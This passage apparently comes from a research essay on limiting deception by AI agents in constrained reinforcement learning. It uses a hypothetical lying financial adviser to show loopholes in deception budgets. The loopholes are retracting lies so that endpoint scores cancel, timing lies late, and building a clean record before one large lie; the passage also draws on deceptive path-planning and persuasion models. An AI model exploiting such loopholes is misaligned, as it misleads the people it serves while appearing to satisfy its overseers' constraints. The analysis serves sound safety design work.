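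Zhang and colleagues argue against checking the cost one step at a time, because actions can affect states much later and an agent may need several steps to get out of a bad state. Instead, they limit the expected discounted cost of everything that follows an action, and they apply this limit in every state the agent visits. They show that a limit of $\varepsilon\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, keeps the average cost over the next $T$ steps within $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $T=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is about 0.017. The limit tightens as $T$ grows, so protecting a long conversation could leave the agent with very few permitted actions.

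Feasibility also depends on the agent's skill. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, a policy trained for only 50 steps satisfied its constraint at first but later violated it, while one trained for 10,000 steps stayed safe. They distinguish a state in which no policy can satisfy the constraint from one in which a particular policy fails to. In the same way, a clumsy adviser might be unable to explain a complicated fund without misleading the client, even though a better adviser could. The clumsy adviser may then be right to stay silent, even if the better one would have a duty to explain the fund. Yang and colleagues trace other failures to the constraint itself, which may cover too few future steps. A per-step deception limit that checks only the next message has this fault.

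### Repairing an impossible limit

If a client arrives with a belief error of 0.8, a limit of 0.3 is impossible to satisfy from the start. In such cases, which fall outside the feasible set, *Safe Score Matching* has the agent stop maximizing reward and try to minimize the worst violation. The agent is not guaranteed to get back inside the set.

This fallback suits a drone that is about to clip a wall, but it works poorly for belief error. The worst violation is a maximum that includes the present step, so for this client it is $0.8-0.3=0.5$ whether the adviser corrects the error or merely avoids increasing it. The fallback therefore gives the adviser no reason to prefer the correction. Adding up the excess over time would give it one, because ten steps at 0.8 add up to an excess of 5, while a correction after one step would keep the total near 0.5. Even a designer who wants a per-step limit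 may therefore need a cumulative cost for when that limit fails.

Another fix is to forbid only increases over the baseline. If the client's error starts at 0.8, it may stay there, but the adviser may not raise it. When the baseline is the prior or silence, the adviser can always comply by saying nothing, but, like the charity worker, it has no obligation to correct the client's error.

A recovery period goes further by giving the adviser a fixed number of steps to bring the error down. The number of steps needed depends on how much the client trusts the adviser. For a naive observer with $\varepsilon=0.2$, two true reports take the error from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, below the limit. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, recovery takes six true reports. If the client ignores the adviser, the error never comes down, so the designer would have to either exempt those cases or accept that the adviser will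 sometimes break the limit for reasons it can't control.

A duty to correct avoids this problem by limiting the adviser's conduct instead of the client's belief. Whenever the adviser has good reason to think that the client's error is above 0.3, it must state the truth clearly. Doing so satisfies the duty even if the client doesn't believe the statement. An adviser who knows the truth can always comply unless something like the court order prevents it. The duty still depends on an estimate of what the client believes, but a wrong estimate does fairly little harm because it usually leads to one unnecessary true statement. The duty also removes much of the incentive to stay silent, at least on matters where the adviser knows the answer.

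The designer could instead stop the agent from getting into states it can't leave. Wachi and colleagues describe work by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) in which the agent must always be able to return to its safe starting state. An adviser under this limit could never create a belief that it couldn't later undo.

### Small risks over many steps

If a per-step limit allows a small chance of deception each time, the chances accumulate. With an independent chance of 1% at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one deception is

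$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63 .$$

If lies at different steps are not independent, the share of conversations that contain a lie depends on which average the designer limits. If the 1% limit applies to the average at each time, an adviser could pick one of the 100 steps at random in every conversation and lie only then. Each step would contain a lie in exactly 1% of conversations, but every client would hear one. The adviser could also meet the limit by lying at every step in 1% of conversations and never in the rest. If the limit instead applies in each state, and the state records whether the adviser has already lied, at most 63% of conversations can contain a lie. The limit would then forbid the first strategy, because an adviser that had picked the last step would be certain to lie when it got there.

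This accumulation also arises in moral philosophy. One proposal is that an absolute prohibition, such as one on killing innocent people, does not apply to acts whose risk of violating it is below some threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006) object to this proposal in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using an example that Tarsney restates in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory in question requires killing a deliberate attacker to save the victims but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens them by accident, and nobody can tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

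Suppose that the threshold is 5% and that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The risk of killing an innocent person is below the threshold for each shot considered alone, so the theory seems to require each one. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is $1-0.96^2$, or 7.8%, so the theory also seems to forbid shooting both.

The same happens to an adviser whose messages may each have at most a 5% chance of misleading the client. If it has two statements to make, each with a 4% chance of misleading the client, it may send them as two messages but not as one, although the client learns the same things either way.

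Tarsney replies that each choice should be judged separately. He argues that a theory that forbids lying forbids a lie now even if that lie is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. Such a theory doesn't add up violations across choices, so it has no separate verdict on the pair of shots that could conflict with its verdicts on each shot. Jackson and Smith also consider a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that this is still two choices, because the marksman controls each skier's fate independently. For the adviser, this suggests that each separate decision about what to convey should count as a step, however those decisions are divided among messages.

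Tarsney admits that the reply has a drawback. If the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, shooting is a single choice with a 7.8% risk, which the theory forbids. Whether he may fire the bullet then depends on whether he could have shot the skiers one at a time, which is hard to believe. Judging each choice separately also doesn't prevent risks from accumulating. Tarsney calculates that a thousand independent risks of 1% give about a 99.996% chance of at least one death.

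A threshold also needs justification, since it is hard to explain why a risk of 5% should be acceptable and one of 6% should not. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. His example is a person with tickets to a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If keeping a promise outranks any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment, painting dominates going to the game once the probability of the promise is at least 50%. Such a threshold would let the adviser make any statement that was more likely than not to be harmless. Tarsney accepts that the threshold looks too lax for serious wrongs and leaves room for stricter rules.

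Accumulated risk can also be judged by who bears it. If a thousand clients each face a 1% chance of being misled, somebody will almost certainly be misled, but none of them has a stronger complaint because of the other 999. A single client who faces a thousand such chances can reasonably object to the whole series, even though each statement seemed acceptable alone. On this view, the designer should add up the risks within each client's dealings with the adviser, not across clients. For a client who will hear 100 statements, keeping the chance of any deception to 5% means limiting it to about 0.05% per statement, a hundredth of the limit that seemed cautious for a single report.

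## Temporary false beliefs and later corrections

An adviser who misleads a client can later tell the truth, and the client may finish the conversation better informed than at the start. A designer then has to decide whether the earlier deception still counts. This decision matters more for a cumulative budget than for a per-step limit, because the budget sums deception across steps, and a later improvement in the client's beliefs may cancel an earlier lie.

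### One conversation, five scores

In a hypothetical example, a client is undecided whether a fund is solvent. The fund is insolvent, so the client's belief error is 0.5. An adviser reports that the fund is solvent, and the error rises to 0.9. It is still 0.9 one step later, when the client invests. The adviser then shows the client the fund's accounts, and the error falls to 0.2.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Does the adviser have a reason to correct the lie? |
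|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint measure | 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.3 | Yes, at any time before the end |
| Sum of increases | 0.4 + 0 + 0 | 0.4 | No |
| Excess over the starting error, summed over steps | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.8 | Yes, as soon as possible |
| Peak error | Highest value | 0.9 | No |
| Error when the client acts | Third value | 0.9 | Yes, but only before the client acts |

The endpoint measure counts this conversation as informative. That is true of the client's beliefs, but the client's money is already in the fund.

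The sum of increases and the peak both register the lie, but neither falls when the adviser corrects it, so limiting either one gives the adviser no incentive to make the correction. The summed excess grows at every step until the adviser corrects the lie. The error when the client acts is probably closest to what the client cares about, but the designer has to know when that happens, and a client may act on the same belief several times, sometimes months after the conversation.

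Some temporary false beliefs do no harm. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* gives the example of a crime writer who must avoid giving away the end of a story. A reader may suspect the wrong character for 300 pages, but doesn't act on the suspicion and learns the truth in the last chapter. An endpoint cost, which counts only the false beliefs that remain at the end, would be zero for the novelist, and that seems right. But it would also be zero for a financial adviser who lied to a client and retracted the lie after the client had invested.

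### Why the changes cancel

Let $e_0$ be the client's belief error at the start and $e_t$ the error after step $t$. If the cost of each step is the signed change in error, the total over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(e_t-e_{t-1})=(e_1-e_0)+(e_2-e_1)+\ldots+(e_H-e_{H-1})=e_H-e_0 .$$

Every error except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the adviser raises the error and later returns it to $e_0$, the total is zero, no matter how high the error rose or how long it stayed high.

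Belief misalignment, the endpoint measure from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, is this total divided by the number of utterances, so positive and negative changes cancel in the same way. If the adviser speaks once at each of the three steps, the score is −0.1. The same paper's deceptive regret, which counts changes in either direction, gives $(0.4+0+0.7)/3$, or about 0.37. This measure is less suitable than it first looks, because the correction contributes 0.7 of the 1.1 and the lie only 0.4.

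The paper recommends belief misalignment for long dialogues because small misleading statements can accumulate. The measure captures this accumulation well as long as the false beliefs last. It is also the right measure if the listener decides only after the conversation, since only the final belief matters then. It is less suitable when the listener acts before the conversation ends.

The adviser with ten matters could exploit this by lying about all of them and then retracting every lie in an eleventh message. If it keeps its commissions, it gains 29 at an endpoint cost of 0, so even a budget of zero permits ten lies. A budget of zero rules out deception only when costs can't be negative, and here each retraction has a cost of −1.

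A per-step limit on changes does not have this loophole. With a limit of 0.1, the adviser's lie about the fund is a violation because it raises the client's error by 0.4, and later corrections cannot undo the violation. An anytime constraint also closes the loophole. The running total of signed changes after step $t$ is $e_t-e_0$, so keeping it at or below $d$ at every step keeps the client's error at or below $e_0+d$. An anytime constraint on changes is therefore equivalent to a per-step limit on the level of error. With $d=0.2$, the client's error could never go above 0.7.

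Discounting makes the cancellation incomplete. If $x_t=e_t-e_0$ and the first step has full weight, rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}(x_t-x_{t-1})=\gamma^{H-1}x_H+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}x_t .$$

The last term adds a small amount for the time the client spends deceived. With $\gamma=0.9$, a lie that adds 0.4 and is reversed by the adviser two steps later contributes $0.4\times(1-0.81)$, or 0.076, to the total, compared with 0.4 if the adviser never reverses it. But the client who invested in the fund ends up better informed than at the start, so the discounted total for that conversation is still negative, at about −0.17.

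One good reason to let changes cancel is that estimates of belief are noisy. Suppose an honest adviser talks to a client whose error stays at 0.2, but the estimate of it alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. Over 20 steps the increases add up to 1.0, more than twice the cost of the lie about the fund, while the endpoint change is 0. A designer who adds up increases will penalize honest advisers for long conversations. Ignoring increases of 0.1 or less would fix this, but a dishonest adviser could then raise the client's error gradually.

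With signed changes, the agent also gains nothing by creating errors in order to correct them. If the designer rewarded corrections without penalizing increases in error, the adviser could earn reward repeatedly by telling the same lie and retracting it.

### Credit from other conversations

Researchers studying constrained learning have met a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) distinguish several ways to score an agent that learns over many episodes. One is to add up each episode's expected cost minus the budget, so that an episode below budget counts as a negative violation and can cancel a positive one elsewhere. An agent can alternate between going over and under budget and finish with a total of zero, which Yu and colleagues note does happen in practice.

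Suppose an adviser in training has a budget of 0.5 false beliefs per conversation. For 100 conversations it always lies about the major matter, and for the next 100 it tells the truth. The first hundred are over budget by a total of 50 and the second hundred are under it by 50, so the score is 0. What researchers call the hard violation counts only the positive part,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[D_k]-d\},$$

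where $D_k$ is the total cost of episode $k$, and comes to 50. It does for episodes what the sum of increases does for steps.

When an adviser corrects its own lie, the person it deceived at least learns the truth, but a deceived client gets nothing from the adviser's honesty with someone else. So even a designer who lets later honesty cancel an earlier lie to the same client on the same question should be reluctant to let honesty with one client cancel a lie to another.

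Even a hard violation of zero guarantees only that each episode's expected cost stays within the budget, so an adviser with a budget of 0.5 could still lie about the major matter half the time.

Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the hard violation at zero with high probability while it learns, but it must start from a policy already known to be safely under budget. Their upper limit on the reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to the gap between that policy's cost and the budget. If the starting policy is an honest adviser with an expected cost of 0.2 from clients' misreadings, tightening the budget from 0.5 to 0.25 shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.05 and makes this limit six times as large.

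### Early lies and late lies

If the cost at each step is the level of false belief, a lie's total cost grows the longer it is believed. In a conversation of $H$ steps, a lie that is fully believed and never corrected has a total cost of $H$ if the adviser tells it at the first step, but only 1 if the adviser tells it at the last. This gives the adviser a reason to deceive late, in addition to its incentive to use up a per-run budget before the end.

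In the example with ten matters, the major matter comes last, so a lie about it uses 1 unit of the budget, and an expected budget of 1 allows the adviser to tell it every time. If the major matter came first, the lie would use 10 units, so the adviser could tell it only one time in ten, and the adviser's gain would fall from 20 to 2. But the client is no better off for hearing the lie at the end, because the false belief persists after the conversation ends.

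If each step at which the client holds a false belief adds 1 to the total, an uncorrected lie at the first of ten steps adds 10, while one at the last step adds only 1. The designer can reduce this imbalance by also counting the steps for which any remaining false belief would typically last after the conversation ends. If that is another 90 steps, the two lies add 100 and 91, so timing hardly matters. Someone has to estimate this number, which depends on things like how soon the client will read a newspaper.

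The possibility of correction also affects when the adviser can lie. If the adviser can retract each lie in its next message and keep the commission, any lie has a cost of just 1, regardless of when it is told. A budget of 1 would then allow a lie about the major matter even if that matter came first. The client would learn the truth quickly, which is what the designer wanted from a level cost, but might already have signed something by then.

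Discounting has the opposite effect because it shrinks costs that come after the gain. Suppose the adviser immediately gains 20 from a false belief that lasts 100 steps, with a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost is 100, so the adviser gains 0.2 per unit of cost. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total cost is about 10, so the gain is about 2 per unit. At a multiplier of 1, the adviser would tell the truth in the first case and lie in the second.

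The effect is stronger if all the harm comes at the end. If the client acts on the false belief only at step 50 and loses 100 by doing so, the discounted cost at step 1 is about 0.57. A discount factor that seems sensible for the adviser's income can give almost no weight to a client's retirement.

When the same discount factor applies to gains and costs, and a false belief lasts forever, the adviser's ratio of gain to cost is the same at every step. If the episode ends at a fixed step, late lies again have a better ratio than early ones, but the difference is smaller than it would be without discounting. Over ten steps with $\gamma=0.9$, the cost per unit of gain for a permanent falsehood is about 6.5 times as high at the first step as at the last, compared with ten times without discounting.

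A designer could discount rewards but not costs, so that distant harms keep their full weight. But if the cost is the change in belief, this encourages early lies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain from a lie at step 10 is worth only 39% of the same gain at step 1, while the cost is unchanged. The agent also has to keep track of the time step, because the penalty in $R-\lambda C$ grows by about 11% per step relative to the reward.

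### How long a deception can last

Researchers in deceptive planning have their own measures of timing, designed mostly to help an agent deceive for longer. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. They call a step truthful if the observer thinks the real destination is more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the step after which every step is truthful.

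Counting steps to this point can mislead. In one of their examples, two paths have their last deceptive points at steps 312 and 203. The first looks better for the convoy, but leaves 200 steps to travel in plain sight, while the second leaves only 10. A convoy could also put off the last deceptive point indefinitely by driving in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore measure progress by

$$\text{path completion at } n=c(s,g)-c(n,g),$$

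where $c(s,g)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from the start $s$ to the real goal $g$, and $c(n,g)$ is the cost from the current place $n$. They describe the difference as one between deceiving longer and deceiving further.

The map limits how far along its route the convoy can keep deceiving the observer. In their model, the observer judges each destination by comparing the cost still to travel with the cost from the start, so there is a radius around the real goal within which every step is truthful. Suppose the start is 13 units from both the real goal and a false one, the two goals are 10 units apart, and the convoy can cross open ground. The observer finds the real goal more likely as soon as the convoy is closer to it than to the false one. The deceptive point nearest the real goal is halfway between the two goals, 5 units from each, so path completion at the last deceptive point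 is at most $13-5=8$.

A designer who wants to limit deception could use this measure to require that the last deceptive point come early. For the client with the insolvent fund, the truth is more likely than the falsehood only at the final value, so the last deceptive point is the third value, when the client invests. The measure is useful here only because someone can compare it with the time of the investment. The client would have avoided the loss if the last deceptive point had come one step before the investment, but not if it had come one step after, regardless of how early in the conversation it came.

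The definition also doesn't account for how wrong the observer is. A step counts as truthful if the observer gives a false answer a probability of 0.49, but deceptive if the probability is 0.50. Masters and Sardina define separate measures of magnitude and density, but they define density as 1 divided by the number of truthful steps. A path with one truthful step has a density of 1 whether it has two deceptive steps or two hundred, so density doesn't measure how long the observer was deceived.

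In path planning, an observer who can see the whole path always learns the destination in the end, because they see the agent stop there. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* found in an experiment with 69 people that deceptive agents hid their true aims better than honest ones, but that these aims still became clearer as people saw more of the agents' actions. Masters and Sardina point out that other deceptions may go undiscovered for months or years, or forever. A conversation, for example, can end without the client learning that the fund their adviser discussed is insolvent.

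Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, give their agent a schedule that sets when deception starts and stops and how strongly the agent heads towards a false goal. In one test, deception switches on after 40 steps and off 300 steps later, either abruptly or with one of the two changes spread over 100 steps. When deception is at full strength, the agent gives no weight to progress towards its real goal. It still reaches that goal in the end, so a measure based only on the observer's final belief would detect no deception.

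Fang and colleagues measure the angles from the agent's direction of travel to the true goal and to the decoy, and score each path by the average difference between them. A negative score means the agent headed mostly for the decoy. They value the average partly because random zigzags cancel out. But long stretches spent favouring each goal can also cancel out. An agent that spends 100 steps with a difference of −1 radian and another 100 with a difference of +1 scores 0, the same as an agent that favoured neither goal.

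Goal recognition design changes an agent's surroundings so that the agent must reveal its goal to an observer sooner. The usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal is clear. For agents that don't plan perfectly, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) computes this number by working out the agent's path to each goal and counting the actions the paths share before they first differ. By this count, an honest adviser and one who lies only about the tenth matter have a distinctiveness of nine, because their first nine reports are the same.

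The worst case is harder to define when actions have random outcomes. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, by Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, shows this with a small example. An agent with three possible goals takes an action that leads to either of two places with equal probability. From each place it can take one more action without revealing its goal, so it can always hide its goal for two actions. An earlier definition gave 1.5 because it compared the goals in pairs, and each pair becomes distinguishable after one action on at least one branch. The paper's new definition tracks all the goals that remain possible and gives 2. This requires adding the set of possible goals to the state, because an agent can reach the same place by two routes that reveal different things about its goal. A designer who adds a client's beliefs to the state takes the same step.

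Wayllace and colleagues also propose expected-case distinctiveness, which gives more weight to likelier goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of agents can hide their goals for ten steps and 99% for six. A change to the surroundings that cuts the six steps to two lowers the average from 6.04 to 2.08, but a designer who looked only at the worst case would see no benefit because it stays at ten. Relying only on the average, however, might mean the designer never deals with the 1%.

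Their method improves either figure by removing actions from the environment without making any goal harder to reach. In the adviser example, the client's bank could refuse to transfer money until the client has received the fund's accounts. The adviser could still lie, but the client would have the correction before acting. This protection requires the client to read the accounts, but it does not require anyone to estimate what the client believes.

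### What a correction leaves behind

All of this assumes that a correction works. For a naive observer, a retraction exactly undoes a lie, because the lie multiplies the odds on the false answer by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ and the retraction divides them by the same number. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the client's error goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5. Getting it down to 0.2 takes stronger evidence than a retraction, which is why the adviser had to produce the accounts. The rule also assumes that the client trusts the adviser as much after learning of the lie as before, which is implausible.

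Psychologists have found that false information often continues to influence people's reasoning after it has been corrected, and they call this the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still drew on the flammable materials to explain features of the fire, such as the smoke. They relied on them less when the messages supplied another cause, such as arson.

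This creates a problem for any measure that tests one fact at a time. A client who has heard the retraction may correctly answer that the fund is insolvent, so the estimated error is low. The same client may still think well of the fund's manager, because the adviser also invented a good record for him. The endpoint measure will include the client's belief about the manager only if the designer listed it.

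Small residues can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of each lie's effect survives its retraction. A lie that raises the error from 0.5 to 0.9 then leaves it at 0.54 after the retraction. If the adviser tells one such lie about each of ten matters and retracts them all, the residues add up to 0.4, as much as one unretracted lie. A designer who assumed that retractions worked completely would record a total of zero.

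The arson result suggests that the adviser should have to do more than withdraw a statement. If it told the client that the fund was sound because a large investor had joined, it should explain what happened with the investor, so that the client doesn't fall back on the old story.

### Two human rules

Two well-known rules give nearly opposite answers about when a later correction excuses a deception. One comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces United States law against deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) says that a seller who makes first contact with a buyer through deception may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A federal appeals court had applied the same principle in *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975), a case about a company that called itself Dollar-A-Day. Customers could find out the real price before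 they signed, but the name had already brought them in.

The company would score zero on an endpoint measure. The FTC's rule applies at first contact, much as a per-step limit does, regardless of what happens afterwards. This makes sense because by the time customers reach the rental desk, they have spent time getting there and passed by competitors with honest names, and learning the price doesn't undo that.

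Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may deceive research participants only if the study's value justifies the deception and there is no feasible way to do the study honestly. They may not deceive participants about anything that could reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

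The code resembles an endpoint rule in that it accepts a false belief if the researcher corrects it in time. But it also limits how serious a deception can be at any moment, and a later explanation can't excuse exceeding that limit. A participant who withdraws their data also takes back what the researcher gained from it.

A designer could apply the same idea to the adviser by making it return its commission whenever it retracts a lie. This rule alone would discourage corrections, because the adviser could keep the commission by staying silent. With an endpoint budget of zero, however, the adviser would have to correct every lie and return the commission it gained, so it would have no reason to lie.

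That addresses the adviser's incentive but not the client's loss, since returning a commission does not recover money from an insolvent fund. For acts that the client can't undo, the designer could refund the cost of a lie only if the adviser corrects it before the client acts on it. The state would then also have to record whether the client has acted. A full refund would still let the adviser lie and retract as often as it liked before the client acted. If a correction refunded only half, each lie that raised the error by 0.4 would leave a cost of 0.2 after its retraction, and a budget of 1 would run out after five such lies.

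## Observers who know the agent may deceive

The clients so far have mostly been naive observers, who trust a report equally whether the adviser lies once a year or every day. A Bayesian observer is harder to mislead because it knows the adviser's policy, including how often it lies and about what, and discounts each report accordingly. But some costs that restrain an adviser with naive clients have no effect when the clients are Bayesian.

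### An average that cannot move

Suppose a fund is as likely to be solvent as insolvent. The adviser always reports a solvent fund as solvent, and lies about an insolvent fund half the time. A naive observer with $\varepsilon=0$ becomes certain of solvency after every reassuring report. A Bayesian client works out that 75% of funds get a reassuring report but only 50% are solvent, so after such a report the client gives solvency a probability of $0.5/0.75$, or 2/3. After a warning, the client gives it a probability of 0. The client's average belief in solvency is $0.75\times\tfrac23+0.25\times0=0.5$, the same as before the report.

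This happens under any policy that the client knows. Multiplying the probability of a message $m$ by the client's belief after hearing it gives the probability that the fund is solvent and the adviser sends $m$. Adding these up over all messages gives the prior:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{solvent}\mid m)=\sum_m P(\text{solvent and } m)=P(\text{solvent}).$$

A designer might measure the client's signed error, which is the client's belief that the fund is solvent, minus 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The average signed error is zero whatever the adviser does, because overestimates for insolvent funds cancel underestimates for solvent ones. A limit on this average therefore permits every policy, including calling every fund solvent.

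The belief error used so far depends on the truth and is never negative, so positive and negative errors can't cancel in this way. A client with belief $p$ has an error of $1-p$ if the fund is solvent and $p$ if it isn't. Since the client's beliefs match the true frequencies, the expected error is $p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$. In the example, this error averages 1/3.

An adviser who lies about half of all insolvent funds still lowers the client's average error from its prior value of 0.5. No policy the client knows can raise the average error, because $2p(1-p)$ is concave and spreading beliefs around the same average cannot increase its average value. An expected budget for the change in belief error from the prior therefore also fails to restrict the adviser. To do so, a designer has to limit the level of error, compare it with the error under full disclosure, or count only the increases. Here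 the adviser lies in a quarter of conversations and each lie raises the error from 0.50 to 0.67, so the increases average about 0.04 per conversation.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists study this kind of observer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits to a reporting policy before learning the facts, and a receiver who knows the policy updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender can produce any distribution of posterior beliefs whose average is the prior, but no others.

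Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, add limits on what the receiver may end up believing. For a function $f$ of the receiver's belief $p$, an ex ante constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[f(p)]\le c$, while an ex post constraint requires $f(p)\le c$ for every belief that the policy can produce. The ex ante constraint resembles an expected budget, and the ex post constraint resembles a strict per-step limit. One application is privacy in online advertising, where $f$ measures how much a signal reveals about a user. An ex post constraint protects each user from a very revealing signal, however rare, while an ex ante constraint limits only the average amount revealed.

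The standard illustration of the model involves a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. This example adds a cost, the judge's expected belief error $2p(1-p)$, and limits it to 0.2.

| Rule | Judge's belief in guilt (share of cases) | Convictions | Convictions of innocent people |
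|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 (40%), 0.5 (60%) | 60% | 30% |
| Average cost at most 0.2 | 0 (50%), 0.5 (40%), 1 (10%) | 50% | 20% |
| Cost at most 0.2 for every belief | 0 (66.2%), 0.887 (33.8%) | 33.8% | 3.8% |
| Full disclosure | 0 (70%), 1 (30%) | 30% | 0% |

Both conviction columns are shares of all cases. With no limit, the prosecutor puts every guilty defendant in one group, adds an equal number of innocent ones, and clears everyone else. The judge knows that half the group is innocent but convicts everyone in it, because a 0.5 probability of guilt is just enough to convict.

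Each ambiguous case has a cost of 0.5, so an average limit of 0.2 allows 40% of cases to be ambiguous. Half of these, or 20% of all cases, have guilty defendants. The other guilty defendants make up 10% of all cases, and the prosecutor proves their guilt at zero cost.

If the limit applies to every belief, the judge's final probability of guilt must be at most 0.113 or at least 0.887, the two solutions of $2p(1-p)=0.2$. The prosecutor can then group only a few innocent defendants with the guilty ones, and the judge convicts $0.3/0.887$, or 33.8%, of all defendants.

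With both limits set at 0.2, the ex post constraint holds the average cost to about 0.068. Lowering the average limit to 0.068 would still not make the two constraints equivalent. The prosecutor would then win convictions in 36.8% of cases, and 6.8% of all cases would end with an innocent person convicted, nearly twice as many as under the ex post constraint. For the same average cost, the prosecutor does better by leaving the judge very unsure in a few cases than slightly unsure in many.

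The average (ex ante) limit can also require more signals than the ex post limit. With $k$ possible states of the world and $m$ constraints, the sender needs at most $k+m$ signals under ex ante constraints, while $k$ are enough under ex post constraints. The $k+m$ bound is due to Doval and Skreta, and Babichenko and colleagues show that it is tight. The prosecutor, with two states and one constraint, uses three signals under the ex ante limit and two under the ex post limit.

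In ordinary persuasion problems the sender can just recommend an action, but here that would use up more of the limit than necessary. If the prosecutor recommended conviction in both the proven and the ambiguous cases, without distinguishing them, the judge's belief would be 0.6 in half of all cases, and average deception would rise to 0.24. A prosecutor using only recommendations would have to accept a 45% conviction rate to stay within 0.2.

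Babichenko and colleagues prove that replacing the same limit on every belief with an average limit multiplies the sender's payoff by at most $M^m$, where $m$ is the number of constraints. The result requires the cost functions to be convex, meaning that spreading beliefs out never lowers the average cost. It also requires that spreading beliefs out never multiplies the sender's average payoff by more than $M$. In their advertising auctions $M$ is 2, so with one constraint, limiting every belief instead of the average reduces the sender's payoff by at most half.

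Neither condition holds for the prosecutor. The cost $2p(1-p)$ falls when beliefs spread out, and the payoff is zero at every belief below 0.5, which no finite $M$ allows. The prosecutor's advantage is modest, at 0.5 to 0.338, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In another example in the paper, where the prior is 0.5 and the cost is the belief itself, the advantage grows without bound as the limit approaches 0.5 from above. A limit on the average cost has no effect here because the average belief is always 0.5, so the sender can reveal everything for a payoff of 0.5. If a limit of 0.55 applies to every belief, the best payoff is about 0.09.

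### Residual error

The judge in this example is often wrong, but not systematically. Of the defendants the judge considers 50% likely to be guilty, exactly half are. The limits therefore control residual error, the error left when the prosecutor withholds information, rather than bias in the judge's beliefs.

This does little to help an innocent defendant when the judge's belief in their guilt has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines deception by how the audience interprets a message and treats the harm it causes separately. Under these definitions, both lying and deception can occur in equilibrium, where all players correctly anticipate one another's strategies. Residual error may therefore include some deception, and a designer who cares about individual cases has reason to limit it.

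This also depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting rule before seeing the evidence. A prosecutor who could choose each report after seeing the evidence would always send whichever one led to conviction. The judge would then learn nothing from the reports, keep the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit everyone.

A reputation can sometimes replace a binding commitment. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player who announces an action in each period and may or may not take it. In one case, the player can secure as much as it would get from a binding commitment by always announcing the action it would most like to commit to and then taking it. This requires the people it deals with to know whether it has kept its word. If they can see the whole history of actions and announcements, however, there may be an equilibrium in which the player gets less.

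### Credibility as a budget

A client who doesn't know the adviser's policy can still learn about it from past reports. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by being consistently accurate, and they may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. As *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes the result, an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits it.

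In a constructed version of the example with the ten matters, the client thinks that the adviser is honest with probability 0.6 and is otherwise an opportunist. The client acts on a report if it is at least 50% likely to be true, and otherwise pays for a second opinion. After each report the client finds out whether it was true, and after one lie the client never trusts the adviser again. A lie earns the opportunist 1 on a routine matter and 20 on the major one, but only if the client acts on it.

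In equilibrium, the opportunist tells the truth nine times and then lies about the major matter, because any earlier lie would gain 1 and forfeit 20. The client can predict this, but still acts on the tenth report because it is 60% likely to come from an honest adviser. The nine true reports haven't changed that figure, since both kinds of adviser would have made them. So a clean record on small matters is no evidence of honesty when everyone knows a larger matter is coming.

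The opportunist behaves just like an adviser with a per-run budget of one lie, so a client who never forgives a lie in effect imposes that budget. This also holds when the stakes are uncertain: in the earlier example with three reports, an opportunist whom the client trusts until the first lie would use the same thresholds as the agent with a budget of one lie. Adding that budget would not change the opportunist's behavior toward this client.

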